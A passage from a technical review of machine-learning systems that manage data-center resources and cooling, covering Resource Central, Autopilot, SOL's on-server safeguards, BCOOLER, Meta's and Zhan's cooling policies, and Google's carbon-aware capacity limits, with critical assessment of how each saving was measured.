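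The scheduler can ignore a forecast with a low confidence score. In this example, it could count the full 4 cores instead, which wastes capacity if the virtual machine uses fewer but adds no risk. When Microsoft discarded forecasts with confidence below 60%, precision (the share of forecasts for a given range that proved correct) was 84% for lifetime and 90% for average processor use. The scheduler can also proceed without a forecast if the service is slow or unavailable. It has less than a tenth of a second for the whole placement decision.

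The first production uses were modest. Besides the scheduler, a program that frees up space by moving virtual machines between servers used the forecasts to choose which machines to move. Microsoft says that between October 2018 and March 2019 this let more than 200 clusters that would otherwise have counted as full keep accepting customers. The evidence on oversubscribing cores came from a simulation, in which a scheduler with forecasts ran out of physical capacity one-sixth as often as one that oversubscribed without them. That comparison somewhat overstates the value of the forecasts, because oversubscribing without them is a weak baseline. A scheduler that doesn't oversubscribe never runs out of cores in this way, though it fits fewer virtual machines.

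### Autopilot: changing the limits of running jobs

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that acts on its own forecasts. A job on Borg consists of tasks, which are usually interchangeable copies of one program running on different machines. Each task has limits on its processor and memory use. Autopilot changes these limits while the job runs and, for some jobs, also changes the number of tasks.

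A memory limit may be hard or soft. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit. It lets a task exceed a soft limit until the machine runs short of memory, then kills tasks that are over their limits. Engineers call either kind of kill an out-of-memory failure.

A job might have 100 tasks to run on machines that each have 64 GB of memory to allocate. Of 100 typical readings of a task's peak memory, 50 are 6 GB, 45 are 7 GB and 5 are 9 GB.

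- With a limit of 16 GB, four tasks fit on a machine and the job needs 25 machines. Even at its busiest, each task leaves 7 GB of its reservation unused.
- With a limit of 9 GB, seven tasks fit on a machine and the job needs 15 machines.
- With a limit of 7 GB, nine tasks fit and the job needs 12 machines. But if the limit is hard, Borg kills every task that reaches 9 GB, and the surviving tasks have to take over its traffic.

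The lowest limit saves three machines compared with 9 GB but causes repeated crashes. A soft limit of 7 GB would usually be safer. If one of nine tasks reaches 9 GB while the others average 6.5 GB, the total is 61 GB and all nine keep running. If three reach 9 GB together, the total is 66 GB and Borg has to kill at least one. An engineer choosing without good data will probably pick 16 GB.

Autopilot's simpler method, the moving-window recommender, uses ordinary statistics. It weights each past reading by 2^(−age / half-life). For memory the half-life is 48 hours, so a two-day-old reading counts half as much as a new one. For most large jobs it then takes the 98th percentile, giving extra weight to high readings. For small jobs, which have fewer tasks to absorb a crash, it takes the recent maximum. It adds a safety margin of 10% to 15% and applies the highest recommendation of the past hour,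 so limits rise quickly and fall slowly. Processor limits are looser because a shortage only slows a task down, and for batch jobs they are set to average use.

The learned recommender chooses the half-life and margin separately for each job. It runs many small models, and each one tries every possible limit L and picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost(L) = w₁ × (readings above L) + w₂ × (readings below L) + w₃ × (1 if L differs from the previous limit, otherwise 0)

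Older readings count for less here too. With w₂ at 1, w₃ at 0 and w₁ at 5, a limit of 7 GB in the example above scores 5 × 5 + 50 = 75 and a limit of 9 GB scores 95. The model uses the limit with the lowest score, so it sets 7 GB. Raising w₁ to 10 brings the score for 7 GB to 100, and the model sets 9 GB instead. Each model then adds its own safety margin. The recommender calculates how each model's limits would have scored in the past and uses the model with the lowest score, with a penalty for switching. Google's engineers tuned the weights in simulations, partly by hand after looking at the jobs that did worst.

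Rzadca and colleagues borrowed ideas from reinforcement learning, but their problem is much easier than cooling. Once a task's memory use is known, Autopilot can calculate how well every other limit would have worked, except in the rare cases where Borg killed the task. A cooling controller can measure only the result of the setpoint it chose.

### Less unused memory and fewer crashes

To measure the effect, Rzadca and colleagues sampled 5,000 long-running jobs from each of four groups over a month. Unused memory is the share of a job's memory limit above its 95th-percentile use. In the table, each job counts once per day, giving about 150,000 job-days per group. A job-day counts as seriously affected if out-of-memory failures hit more than five tasks or a seventh of the job's tasks, whichever is larger.

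| Who sets the limit | Average unused memory | Failures per task per day | Seriously affected job-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| Engineers, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, learned | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

Jobs managed by Autopilot wasted less memory and crashed less, even though lower limits should cause more crashes. One reason is that engineers rarely revisit the limits they set. Among 10,000 jobs with manual limits, Google counted 334 changes in a month. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often per job, although it changed nothing on about 70% of job-days.

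Google claims that Autopilot cuts the number of severely affected jobs by a factor of ten. This is true of the learned recommender when compared with manual soft limits, but compared with hard limits the factor is about eight. Most of the improvement came from the moving window, which uses no machine learning. Switching to the learned recommender recovered more memory but raised the average failure rate more than sixfold. Rzadca and colleagues say they intended this trade-off, because the learned recommender allows occasional crashes in jobs that can tolerate them. Its failures were also less likely to recur in the same job. Of the jobs that crashed, 80% crashed on four days or fewer in the month under the learned recommender, compared with 21 days or fewer under the moving window.

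These are comparisons between different jobs, not a randomized experiment. Google ran some randomized tests on small groups, but it needed owners' consent to move large, important jobs. Rzadca and colleagues also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month, to reduce the bias. Average unused memory fell from 75% to 20%, and wasted memory from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Job-days with at least one out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48.

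The memory saving is convincing. The drop in failures is harder to attribute to better predictions, because almost all of these jobs had hard limits before the switch to Autopilot, which uses soft ones. Soft limits alone would prevent some crashes.

By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of the resource use across Google's fleet. That figure includes jobs whose limits came from the moving window rather than machine learning. Autopilot also accepts formulas that job owners write themselves, and three months after Google introduced that option, such formulas managed 13% of the fleet's resources.

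Google reached 48% gradually. It tested each new recommender on recorded data, then ran it in production without acting on its output, then let it set limits for a small share of users in one cluster. It then extended the recommender cluster by cluster, several hours apart, and could roll it back. Engineers who still set their own limits could see on a dashboard what limits Autopilot would have set. One dashboard recorded a memory leak that started causing crashes at about 17:30, and the engineer on call didn't manage to raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised it sooner, giving engineers more time to find the leak. Eventually Google turned Autopilot on by default for new jobs and small existing ones, and let owners opt out.

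### SOL: safeguards for learning on the server

Resource Central's models change once a day, and Autopilot works from five-minute summaries, but some decisions on a server must be made within milliseconds, before a central service could reply. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) studied the small management programs that run beside customers' virtual machines on every Azure server, which they call agents in an older sense than today's AI agents. Azure had 77 of these agents. None learned on the server, but Wang and colleagues judged that 27 could benefit from doing so.

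A model that learns on the server is hard to vet beforehand because it starts learning only once a customer's workload is running. The SOL framework requires developers to write safeguards along with the model. It splits each agent into a model loop, which collects data and makes predictions, and an actuator loop, which changes the server's settings. The actuator loop keeps running if the model loop stalls.

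Wang and colleagues' main example, SmartOverclock, decides once a second whether to run a virtual machine's cores at 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. It uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and picks a speed at random 10% of the time to keep learning. Higher speeds help some programs and only waste power on others. Its safeguards each deal with a different failure:

- **Bad data.** The agent discards readings outside their possible range before the model can learn from them.
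- **An inaccurate model.** The agent compares the reward it gets from overclocking with what it would expect at normal speed. If the average over ten seconds is too low, SOL blocks the model's predictions and sends the normal speed in their place. The model keeps learning, so it can recover.
- **A late decision.** Every prediction has an expiry time. If no fresh one arrives within five seconds, the actuator returns the cores to normal speed.
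- **Harm that the other checks miss.** The actuator measures whether the processor is doing useful work, whatever the model predicts, and stops overclocking if it isn't.

Operators also get a cleanup command that stops an agent and restores normal settings, even if the agent has crashed and the operator knows nothing about how it works.

To test the safeguards, Wang and colleagues deliberately broke the agent.

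| Fault in SmartOverclock | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of speed readings out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Model always picks the top speed for a program that is waiting for its disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Model stalls for 30 seconds just as the work ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |

Discarding misleading readings also worked for SmartHarvest, which lends a virtual machine's idle cores to other work and must return them when their owner needs them. Every 25 milliseconds, it predicts how many cores the owner will use. When it learned from readings taken while the owner was using every core, it underestimated demand, and the owner's slowest responses took up to 40% longer. When it discarded those readings, the slowdown stayed well below 10%.

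A third agent, SmartMemory, benefited from checks on its model as well as on its results. It moves little-used data to slower memory and aims to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload that Wang and colleagues designed to confuse it, the agent met that target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the check on results, it took several minutes to recover from a run of bad predictions. The check on the model stopped those predictions before they did harm.

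These tests all ran on a single server, with faults that Wang and colleagues chose. A range check catches out-of-range readings, but a counter that drifts while still giving plausible values would pass it, so the later checks would have to detect the damage. The results show that the safeguards work against the failures they were built for, but not how often other kinds would occur in a fleet.

### Authority and the cost of a wrong prediction

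The five questions about authority have quite different answers for the three systems.

| | Resource Central | Autopilot | SOL's test agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may change | Nothing directly | Memory and processor limits, number of tasks | Core speed, loans of idle cores, location of data in memory |
| Range | Set by the rules of the program that uses the forecast | The owner's bounds and quota, and the size of a machine | Three speeds, idle cores, two kinds of memory |
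| How often | A forecast for each request | When use changes; at most six or seven limit changes on 99% of job-days | From every 25 milliseconds to about every 38 seconds |
| Approval | No person approves a forecast | The owner accepts the system, not each change | No person approves an action |
| Override | The program can ignore the forecast | The owner can opt out or supply a formula; Google can roll back | Automatic safeguards and the operators' cleanup command |

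Resource Central has the least formal authority, but its forecasts go to software rather than people, so it isn't advisory in the sense that Google's 2016 cooling tool was. By March 2019 it was answering about 1.5 billion queries a day, or roughly 17,000 a second. People control it by writing the rules for how the forecasts are used.

A wrong prediction from any of these systems usually does little harm, whereas a bad cooling setpoint can warm every server in a hall. After a wrong prediction, Azure moves a virtual machine or Borg restarts a task, typically within tens of seconds. Google builds its services to survive the loss of a task because machines fail and Borg regularly evicts tasks to install updates.

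Wrong predictions do more harm when many occur together. Autopilot normally gives all of a job's tasks the same limit, so a limit that is too low can get many of them killed in the same busy hour, leaving the remaining tasks to handle more traffic. Raising a limit can also cause problems, because if the larger task no longer fits on its machine alongside the others, Borg evicts lower-priority tasks, which may then displace even lower-priority tasks elsewhere. Google cut the number of priority levels to reduce these cascades. Oversubscribed servers have a similar problem if customers who are normally busy at different times all become busy at once, for example during a major news event.

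A faulty update could also reach every server at once. If SmartOverclock failed on thousands of servers together, the extra power and heat would be a problem for the whole building, which a test on one server can't measure. Google's practice of releasing updates one cluster at a time is a sensible defense, because a service can shift its traffic to clusters that don't have the update yet. It protects less well against a model that passes every test but fails months later, when demand changes everywhere.

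### Use in 2025 and 2026

The usage figures for Resource Central date from 2019 and those for Autopilot from 2020, so they don't show how much either system controls today. Autopilot's influence spread beyond Google. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, has a tool for setting memory and processor limits, and Rzadca and colleagues say its approach came directly from Autopilot's moving window.

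Research on oversubscription has continued at Microsoft. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns over time to oversubscribe all of a server's resources, including memory. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, includes Eli Cortez, first author of the Resource Central paper, and Ricardo Bianchini, who worked on both Resource Central and SOL.

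## 2021 to 2025: how a cooling controller chooses its actions, and what field tests found

Gamble and Gao said little about how Google's 2018 cooling controller picked one combination of settings out of billions. Luo and colleagues describe a related controller, BCOOLER, step by step, including what went wrong.

### From sensor readings to a command

BCOOLER sends the plant 12 settings every five minutes. At one site, these included the water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52 °F, or about 4 to 11 °C), the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use.

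A neural network estimates the effects of each proposed combination of settings. Its inputs are the 12 proposed settings and 50 sensor readings, which the team selected from 176. It makes 25 predictions about the next 15 minutes. One is the plant's average power. Each of the other 24 is the highest value that a reading with a limit, such as a water temperature, will reach (or the lowest, if the limit is a minimum). Each training example pairs the readings and settings at a past moment with what happened in the following 15 minutes. A plant produces almost 300 examples a day, and the software retrains the network daily on the data collected so far.

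BCOOLER uses an ensemble of ten such networks, each starting from different random weights and receiving the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be close together for situations common in the data and further apart for rare ones. BCOOLER uses the average of the predictions, μ, as its estimate and their standard deviation, σ, as a measure of uncertainty.

The software then makes each decision in four steps:

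1. **Generate candidates.** A coarse grid would contain about 10 million combinations. The software builds combinations one setting at a time and drops any that break an action constraint, which leaves about 100,000. Most are small changes from the present settings, and a few are large.
2. **Filter.** A candidate stays only if μ + ασ ≤ u for every reading with an upper limit u. The multiplier α was 1 in the trials.
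3. **Exploit, 95% of the time.** The software takes the remaining candidate with the lowest value of μ + ασ for power, so uncertainty counts against a candidate.
4. **Explore, 5% of the time.** It draws a remaining candidate at random, with better odds for those with a low μ − ασ for power, so uncertainty now counts in a candidate's favor.

The controller has to finish each decision within a minute, while the readings are still current. It makes 288 decisions a day and explores in about 14 of them.

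Suppose the water must stay at or below 46 °F and three candidates are left. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted temperature | Temperature plus uncertainty | Predicted power | Power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45.2 ± 1.0 °F | 46.2 °F | 390 ± 30 kW | 420 kW |
| B | 44.8 ± 0.5 °F | 45.3 °F | 410 ± 10 kW | 420 kW |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.4 °F | 44.4 °F | 430 ± 5 kW | 435 kW |

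The filter removes A. Its predicted temperature is below the limit, but including uncertainty raises it to 46.2, which is above the limit. The controller then chooses B over C because B is predicted to use 420 kW and C 435 kW. A controller that ignored uncertainty could have picked A, which ties with B for the lowest predicted power.

A would also score best when the controller explores, at 390 − 30 = 360 kW, but the controller chooses only among candidates that passed the filter. B scores 400 kW and C scores 425 kW, so the controller is somewhat more likely to choose B.

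Even with the safety margin, a candidate that only just passed the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time if the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Also, σ measures only how far the ten networks' predictions differ from one another. Networks trained on the same records can share a mistake, so σ can be small even when the prediction is wrong.

### Models that ignored their own settings

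The early networks predicted well but were useless for control. The plant's old control program, its sequence of operations, had held many settings constant throughout the historical records, so a network could get a low error using only the weather and the load. Luo and colleagues found that the predictions often didn't depend on the proposed settings at all. All 100,000 candidates then got the same prediction, and the choice among them was arbitrary.

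Ordinary error measures didn't reveal the problem, so the team wrote tests for it. They took data recorded at one moment, changed a single setting and checked whether the model's prediction moved as engineers expected. For example, they raised or lowered a chiller's 42 °F setpoint by half a degree, or switched from two chillers to one at low load. They tested a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model. They accepted a higher prediction error for a better score.

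Limiting each output to the relevant inputs solved part of the problem, but the networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. So the team stopped training on the old program's records and used only data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though there was only about a tenth as much of it. Lazic and colleagues had also found records of normal operation less useful than data collected by deliberately varying the controls. Collecting such data requires operators to let a learned controller try different settings on a working plant.

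BCOOLER also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller saved energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which gave exactly 45 °F on the main sensor. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer during maintenance, the same setpoint would deliver 47 °F water, above the limit, and the networks would need new data to adjust.

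### Limits, violations and the old program

The two companies and the building managers drew up 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The managers could recognize unsafe situations but had never had to list them all in advance. One temperature limit was a nested formula involving six other quantities.

Some of the constraints contradicted each other, so at times no candidate action satisfied them all. Others barred BCOOLER from actions that the old program was already taking, so the team and Trane relaxed them. Like any untested software, the limits that engineers write for a learned system can be wrong: too strict in some places and perhaps too loose in others.

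Luo and colleagues state in their introduction that the system saved energy "while satisfying system constraints", but their detailed results show that BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, not always. It did so about as often as the old program, and both controllers broke some limits that were too tight until the team changed them. Matching the old program is a sensible standard for comfort cooling, where the managers tolerated small violations, but an operator of servers might want a stricter one.

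The team wrote rules by hand for one of the most important decisions, how many chillers to run, and left the remaining settings to the learned system. They did this because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing the number meant predicting cooling demand over the next two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The old program ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to give BCOOLER control. The old program took over again automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce any valid action. DeepMind and Google's team or Trane could also shut BCOOLER off manually, after which a person at Trane had to turn it on again. These safeguards are easier to judge than the eight Google described in 2018 because the conditions for losing control are explicit.

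### Two trials on alternating days

The first trial was at a university, where one chiller plant cooled several buildings. The second was in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted about three months. BCOOLER and the old program ran the plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each also ran on every day of the week once a fortnight.

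The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and weighted the differences by how often each combination occurred. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex.

This is much better evidence than the single day of results Google published from 2016 or its 2018 comparison with past performance. The team had also tuned the old program while preparing the sites, so BCOOLER beat a stronger baseline. Luo and colleagues suggest that it would save more at a typical plant. That is probably true, but tuning alone could achieve part of the extra saving.

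The trials compared two complete packages, so they can't show how much the neural networks contributed. The rules for the number of chillers were also new and may account for some of the 9% and 13% savings. The team wanted to test the parts separately, but the trials were too short to run each version for long enough under varied conditions.

Savings over a full year could also differ, because the published breakdown covers July 19 to November 1, 2021. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, perhaps because a plant near its full capacity leaves the controller few choices. They would probably be smaller in a hot summer or at a heavily loaded data center.

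The cumulative saving rose during that trial. The team says more training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may have contributed. Google had attributed the rise from 12% to about 30% at its own sites to more data, but software fixes and cooler weather could also have played a part there.

### Whether Google's controller is reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues, whose ties to Google put them in a position to know, call their core algorithm "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". But Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts only BCOOLER as a field case of reinforcement learning, and won't count Google's data-center cooling as one until a public primary source establishes that it used a reinforcement-learning controller rather than predictive control.

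Both positions can be right, because BCOOLER is a borderline case of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is supposed to maximize a reward accumulated over time, but BCOOLER's networks predict only three steps ahead, and fixed rules make the decision with the longest-lasting consequences. On a typical step, the software predicts the results of many settings and picks the best, which is also how Gamble and Gao describe Google's system.

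The label fits BCOOLER because the controller deliberately tries uncertain settings on a working plant and retrains on the results. The training uses logged data, but BCOOLER produced the most useful part of that data by exploring. Rawat's account, that BCOOLER is trained offline because experiments in a live building are expensive and unsafe, is therefore only half right.

Gamble and Gao mention no such exploration. They say that Google's controller dropped low-confidence actions, but it could have done that on most steps and still explored on a few, and the word "similar" doesn't show whether it did. If it did explore, Google was running small experiments on the cooling of live servers, and an outsider judging the controller's authority would want to know how many and within what range.

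Calling a controller "reinforcement learning" gives little information about how it chooses its actions. In *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale*, Cui, Yap and colleagues (2023) describe Amazon's system for rooftop air-conditioning units at more than 200 sites. They don't mention data centers, so their results are evidence about other buildings. They use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm but acknowledge that the task doesn't require one, because each hour's decision can be optimized on its own. They found it easier to handle the relationship between temperature, humidity and energy with a neural network than with hand-written rules.

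### Meta trains in a simulator

Meta avoided live experiments by training its controller in a simulator. Since 2021, a learned policy has directly set how much air the supply fans push into the server halls in one pilot region. These buildings cool with outside air, which passes through filters and, when it is too hot or dry, a mist of water. Reducing the airflow saves fan energy and, in hot or dry weather, water.

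The ordinary rule calculates the airflow from a few inputs, such as server power, cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles. To replace it, engineers built a physics-based simulator of the building, including its shape, materials and equipment. Starting from a recorded state of the data center, the training software tries different airflows in the simulator, scores the predicted results and keeps the best pairs of state and airflow. A neural network then learns from these pairs to choose an airflow setpoint directly from sensor readings.

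The search therefore happens during training, whereas BCOOLER searches again every five minutes. A simulator can also model a heat wave the site has never had, or a new building with no records. BCOOLER's team had no simulator accurate enough for their plants.

According to Meta, the pilot has cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, with temperatures always within specification. Because fan power rises with the cube of speed, a 20% energy saving requires only about 7% less airflow. Meta compares the learned setpoint with the one the building management system would have used and notes that airflow savings are easy to convert to energy savings. It doesn't describe switching the policy off for comparison, so some or all of the 20% saving may be based on an estimate of what the fans would have consumed under the old system.

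The figure also covers only the supply fans. If less air arrives, the servers' own fans may speed up and offset some of the energy savings. Meta limits this risk by requiring the simulated cold aisle to stay cool enough or at a higher pressure than the hot aisle, but it gives no figure for the server fans or the whole site.

The policy sets only one value, while separate control loops regulate temperature and humidity. In its account, Meta does not specify how often the policy acts, within what range, or who can override it. By 2024, the company was extending the method to its other existing data centers and planned to use it in designing new AI sites, whose liquid cooling is a different control problem.

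### Learning from old records alone

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that simulated server rooms differ so much from real ones that policies trained in simulators are almost impossible to deploy. Meta's pilot is evidence against so strong a claim, but Meta's policy sets only one airflow value. The controller of Zhan and colleagues chooses up to 22 settings, the fan speed and valve opening for each of up to 11 air handlers in one room.

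Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on a fixed set of records, without experiments. Zhan and colleagues had 15 and 20 months of five-minute readings from two server rooms in a large commercial data center in China. The old controllers had seldom tried anything unusual, the same weakness in the data that made BCOOLER's early networks ignore the control settings. BCOOLER's team solved this with exploration, while Zhan's team built extra assumptions into the model.

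One assumption concerns the room's layout. The network represents sensors and air handlers as points in a graph and links those that affect each other. Another assumption is a consistency rule that the team calls time-reversal symmetry. One part of the model predicts the change from the present state to the next, another predicts the change back, and training penalizes any mismatch. Heat flow in a room isn't reversible, so the rule is best understood as a check on the model's internal consistency. The rule reduced prediction errors, and in six-hour tests on a small testbed it also led to a more efficient controller.

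The reward for each step is:

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(Tc − ρT)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(Tl − ρL))

Here f is an air handler's fan speed and o is its valve opening. Tc is a cold-aisle temperature, Tl is the temperature of air leaving an air handler, and ρT and ρL are their respective limits. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β weights bring the terms to a similar scale.

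The temperature terms rise smoothly, adding 0.05 to the sum for a sensor 3 °C below its limit, 0.69 for one at the limit and 3.05 for one 3 °C above it. Training therefore balances overheating against fan energy, whereas BCOOLER's filter rejects any candidate action that it predicts will cross a limit. Luo and colleagues had avoided such penalties because they found the penalty values very hard to choose. On the testbed, multiplying the main temperature weight by 5 and by 10 made little difference, and the cold aisle stayed below its limit each time.

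A second formula keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. Training maximizes the predicted long-run reward, minus the squared distance between the policy's settings and the recorded ones, minus the consistency error. The finished policy runs on a server inside the data center. Every five minutes, the software averages the policy's latest output with the previous four and writes the result directly to the air handlers. The averaging softens a single erratic output, but a necessary change takes 20 minutes to reach the air handlers in full.

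The data center's operator provided the strongest safeguard by limiting how many air handlers the policy could control. At first it allowed only 4 per room, and ordinary PID controllers ran the rest. After seeing the results, it allowed 6 and finally all of them.

The table shows the air handlers' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Period in 2024 | Controller | Room A | Room B |
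|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 and 6 | PID | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| May 7 and 8 | Learned, 4 air handlers | 3.62, 3.68 | 5.16, 5.18 |
| May 9 | Learned, 6 air handlers | 3.63 | 5.19 |
| September 23 to 29 | Learned, all air handlers | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Late October to mid-November | Learned, all air handlers | 3.40 | 4.85 |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21%. The highest values, 20% and 21%, come from comparing one or two days of the learned policy in autumn with days of PID control in May. Comparisons within May give 14% to 18%, which is the safer range, though each test lasted less than a day. The team also ran the learned policy for two weeks in June and the PID controllers for the next two weeks, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load. This test was longer, but the controllers did not alternate as they did in BCOOLER's trials, so it was less protected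 from changes in conditions.

These savings were measured only at the air handlers, though the paper's summary describes them as savings "in the DC cooling system". In the two rooms, they equal between 0.6% and 1.2% of the servers' energy. The policy typically slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. The team looked for this in two short before-and-after tests and saw no clear change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. This is reassuring, but neither reading measures the chillers' energy use.

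The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total without breaking a temperature or operating limit. This is a good record, but a short one for a data center. If violations happen at random at a constant rate, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every four weeks.

Reports of energy savings need to include temperatures, because a controller can always save energy by cooling less. On the testbed, which had 22 servers and one air-conditioning unit, two rival learning methods cut energy use but let the cold aisle exceed its 22 °C limit, which the team considered unacceptable.

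### Comparing the savings claims

Google's earlier systems belong in the same comparison.

| Controller | Reported saving | Baseline | Length of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory tool, 2016 | 40% of cooling energy | Same site with the advice off | One published day |
| Google's direct control, 2018 | About 30% less energy per ton of cooling | Past performance | Nine months of operation |
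| Google's server-floor controller, 2018 | 6% to 9% of server-floor cooling cost | PID controllers on other days | One day against a week |
| BCOOLER (Luo and colleagues) | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Tuned rules on alternate days | About three months per site |
| Meta's airflow policy | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water | The older airflow rule | A couple of years |
| Zhan and colleagues' policy | 14% to 21% of air-handler energy | PID controllers on other days | Hours to two weeks |

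The percentages can't be ranked because nearly every row gives savings as a share of a different total. Even so, the best-designed trial reports some of the smallest savings, as one would expect if weak comparisons inflate results, but six systems in very different plants are too few to prove that they do.

At the illustrative site used earlier, where cooling uses about 4% of the energy, cutting all cooling energy by 9% to 13% would save only about 0.4% to 0.5% of the site's energy. That can still pay for the software at a large site, but it would do little to offset the growth in computing load.

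The choice of baseline probably matters most. In Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, the PID controllers left several fans at almost the same speed for long periods. Fan power varies with the cube of speed, so slowing fans by about 6% cuts their energy use by 16%, and an engineer might achieve some of that saving by hand. A fair test would compare machine learning with a recently tuned fixed rule, as BCOOLER's trials came close to doing.

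Rawat finds that carefully measured gains from reinforcement learning in production, in fields such as ride dispatch and online advertising, are typically 1% or 2%, because existing methods are already good. The much larger percentages in cooling may partly reflect poor settings at many cooling plants.

Every figure in the table comes from people who built the system or had a stake in it. Trane made both the building management system and the rules that BCOOLER was tested against, and its staff co-wrote the paper. Global Data Solutions, which supported Zhan and colleagues' experiments, supplied four of the authors and some of the funding. These interests don't make the results wrong, and Luo and colleagues' account is more credible because they report failed models and broken limits. Meta and Google published short posts without the underlying data, so readers have to take more on trust.

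Most research on such controllers never reaches a working building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had tested them only in simulation, while 5 had reached physical hardware or a production site. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the paper is a preprint, its authors list no institution, and they classified each study once, from its abstract. But the imbalance fits the problems BCOOLER's team had, such as drifting sensors and contradictory limits, which a simulation can easily leave out.

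Amazon's rooftop system covers more than 10,000 units, but the 5% saving that Cui and colleagues report was calculated for one unit from a month of its historical data. They withhold the live results as proprietary. They expect to save over $250,000 a year, or roughly $25 per unit, before cloud costs of up to $50,000.

Amazon's system was still advisory in 2023. It displayed recommended settings on a web page, and building operators reviewed them and typed them in. The software did not change the settings itself because operators did not yet trust the algorithm and because the connection it needed posed a security risk. That connection would also give it access to more critical settings that could shut a unit down.

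## 2020 to 2026: forecasts that limit capacity and power

A cooling controller has to remove whatever heat the servers produce. Google and Microsoft have also built software that changes the servers' workload by delaying jobs or slowing processors. Google uses these limits to reduce carbon emissions, and Microsoft uses them to run more servers on the same power supply. Electricity companies now want such limits so that they can connect new data centers sooner.

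### Google's hourly capacity limits

Electricity is cleaner at some hours than others because the mix of solar, wind, gas and coal on a grid changes through the day. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google delays work until the cleaner hours. The system affects only flexible jobs, such as video processing and some machine learning, which can wait as long as they finish within 24 hours. It does not delay Search, Maps, YouTube or cloud customers' virtual machines.

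Every day the software prepares a plan for the next one:

1. It fetches hourly forecasts of carbon intensity (the CO₂ emitted per kilowatt-hour) for each local grid from an outside company, Tomorrow.
2. It forecasts each cluster's inflexible processor use hour by hour, and its flexible use for the day as a whole.
3. It converts processor use into power with a model that it refits daily for each group of a few thousand machines.
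4. An optimizer chooses a capacity limit for every cluster and hour.
5. Borg receives the limits before the day begins. When a cluster reaches its limit, Borg queues further flexible jobs.

The load forecasts are weighted averages of past weeks, with recent weeks counting more, plus a linear correction for how far the previous day differed from the weekly forecast. These fairly simple statistics work because Google only has to predict the total for a cluster, not individual jobs, which are very uncertain. For inflexible use, the median error was below 10% in more than 90% of clusters. Forecasts of flexible use were less accurate.

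The optimizer minimizes the cost of carbon plus the cost of peak power:

λe × Σ η(h) × P(h) + λp × Σ y

Here η(h) is the carbon intensity in hour h, P(h) is a cluster's expected power and y is its highest power of the day. The sums cover all clusters. Google puts a price on each kilogram of CO₂ (λe) and on each megawatt of peak power (λp). The limit for an hour is then:

limit(h) = [I(h) + (1 + δ(h)) × F/24] × R(h)

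I(h) is the predicted inflexible use in hour h, and F is the day's flexible use, including a safety margin. The optimizer chooses δ(h), which raises or lowers the flexible work in that hour. The δ values must sum to zero over the day, so the optimizer can move work but not cancel it. R(h) is the ratio of reserved to used capacity.

An invented cluster with a two-hour day illustrates the trade-off. Inflexible jobs use 60 units of processor capacity in each hour, and flexible jobs need a total of 40 units over the two hours. The cluster draws 400 kW plus 5 kW per unit in use. Generating electricity emits 0.5 kg of CO₂ per kWh in the first hour and 0.3 kg in the second.

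| | Flexible work in each hour | Power in each hour | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 20 and 20 units | 800 and 800 kW | 640 kg |
| Half the first hour's share delayed | 10 and 30 units | 750 and 850 kW | 630 kg |

The delay saves 10 kg of CO₂ but raises the peak by 0.05 MW. If carbon costs $0.10 per kg, the saving is worth $1. At a peak price of $10 per MW per day, the higher peak costs $0.50, so the optimizer delays the work. At $30, it costs $1.50, so the optimizer does not delay the work. If jobs reserve 20% more than they use, the limits for the delayed version are 84 units in the first hour and 108 in the second.

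### Protection for delayed jobs, and the measured effect

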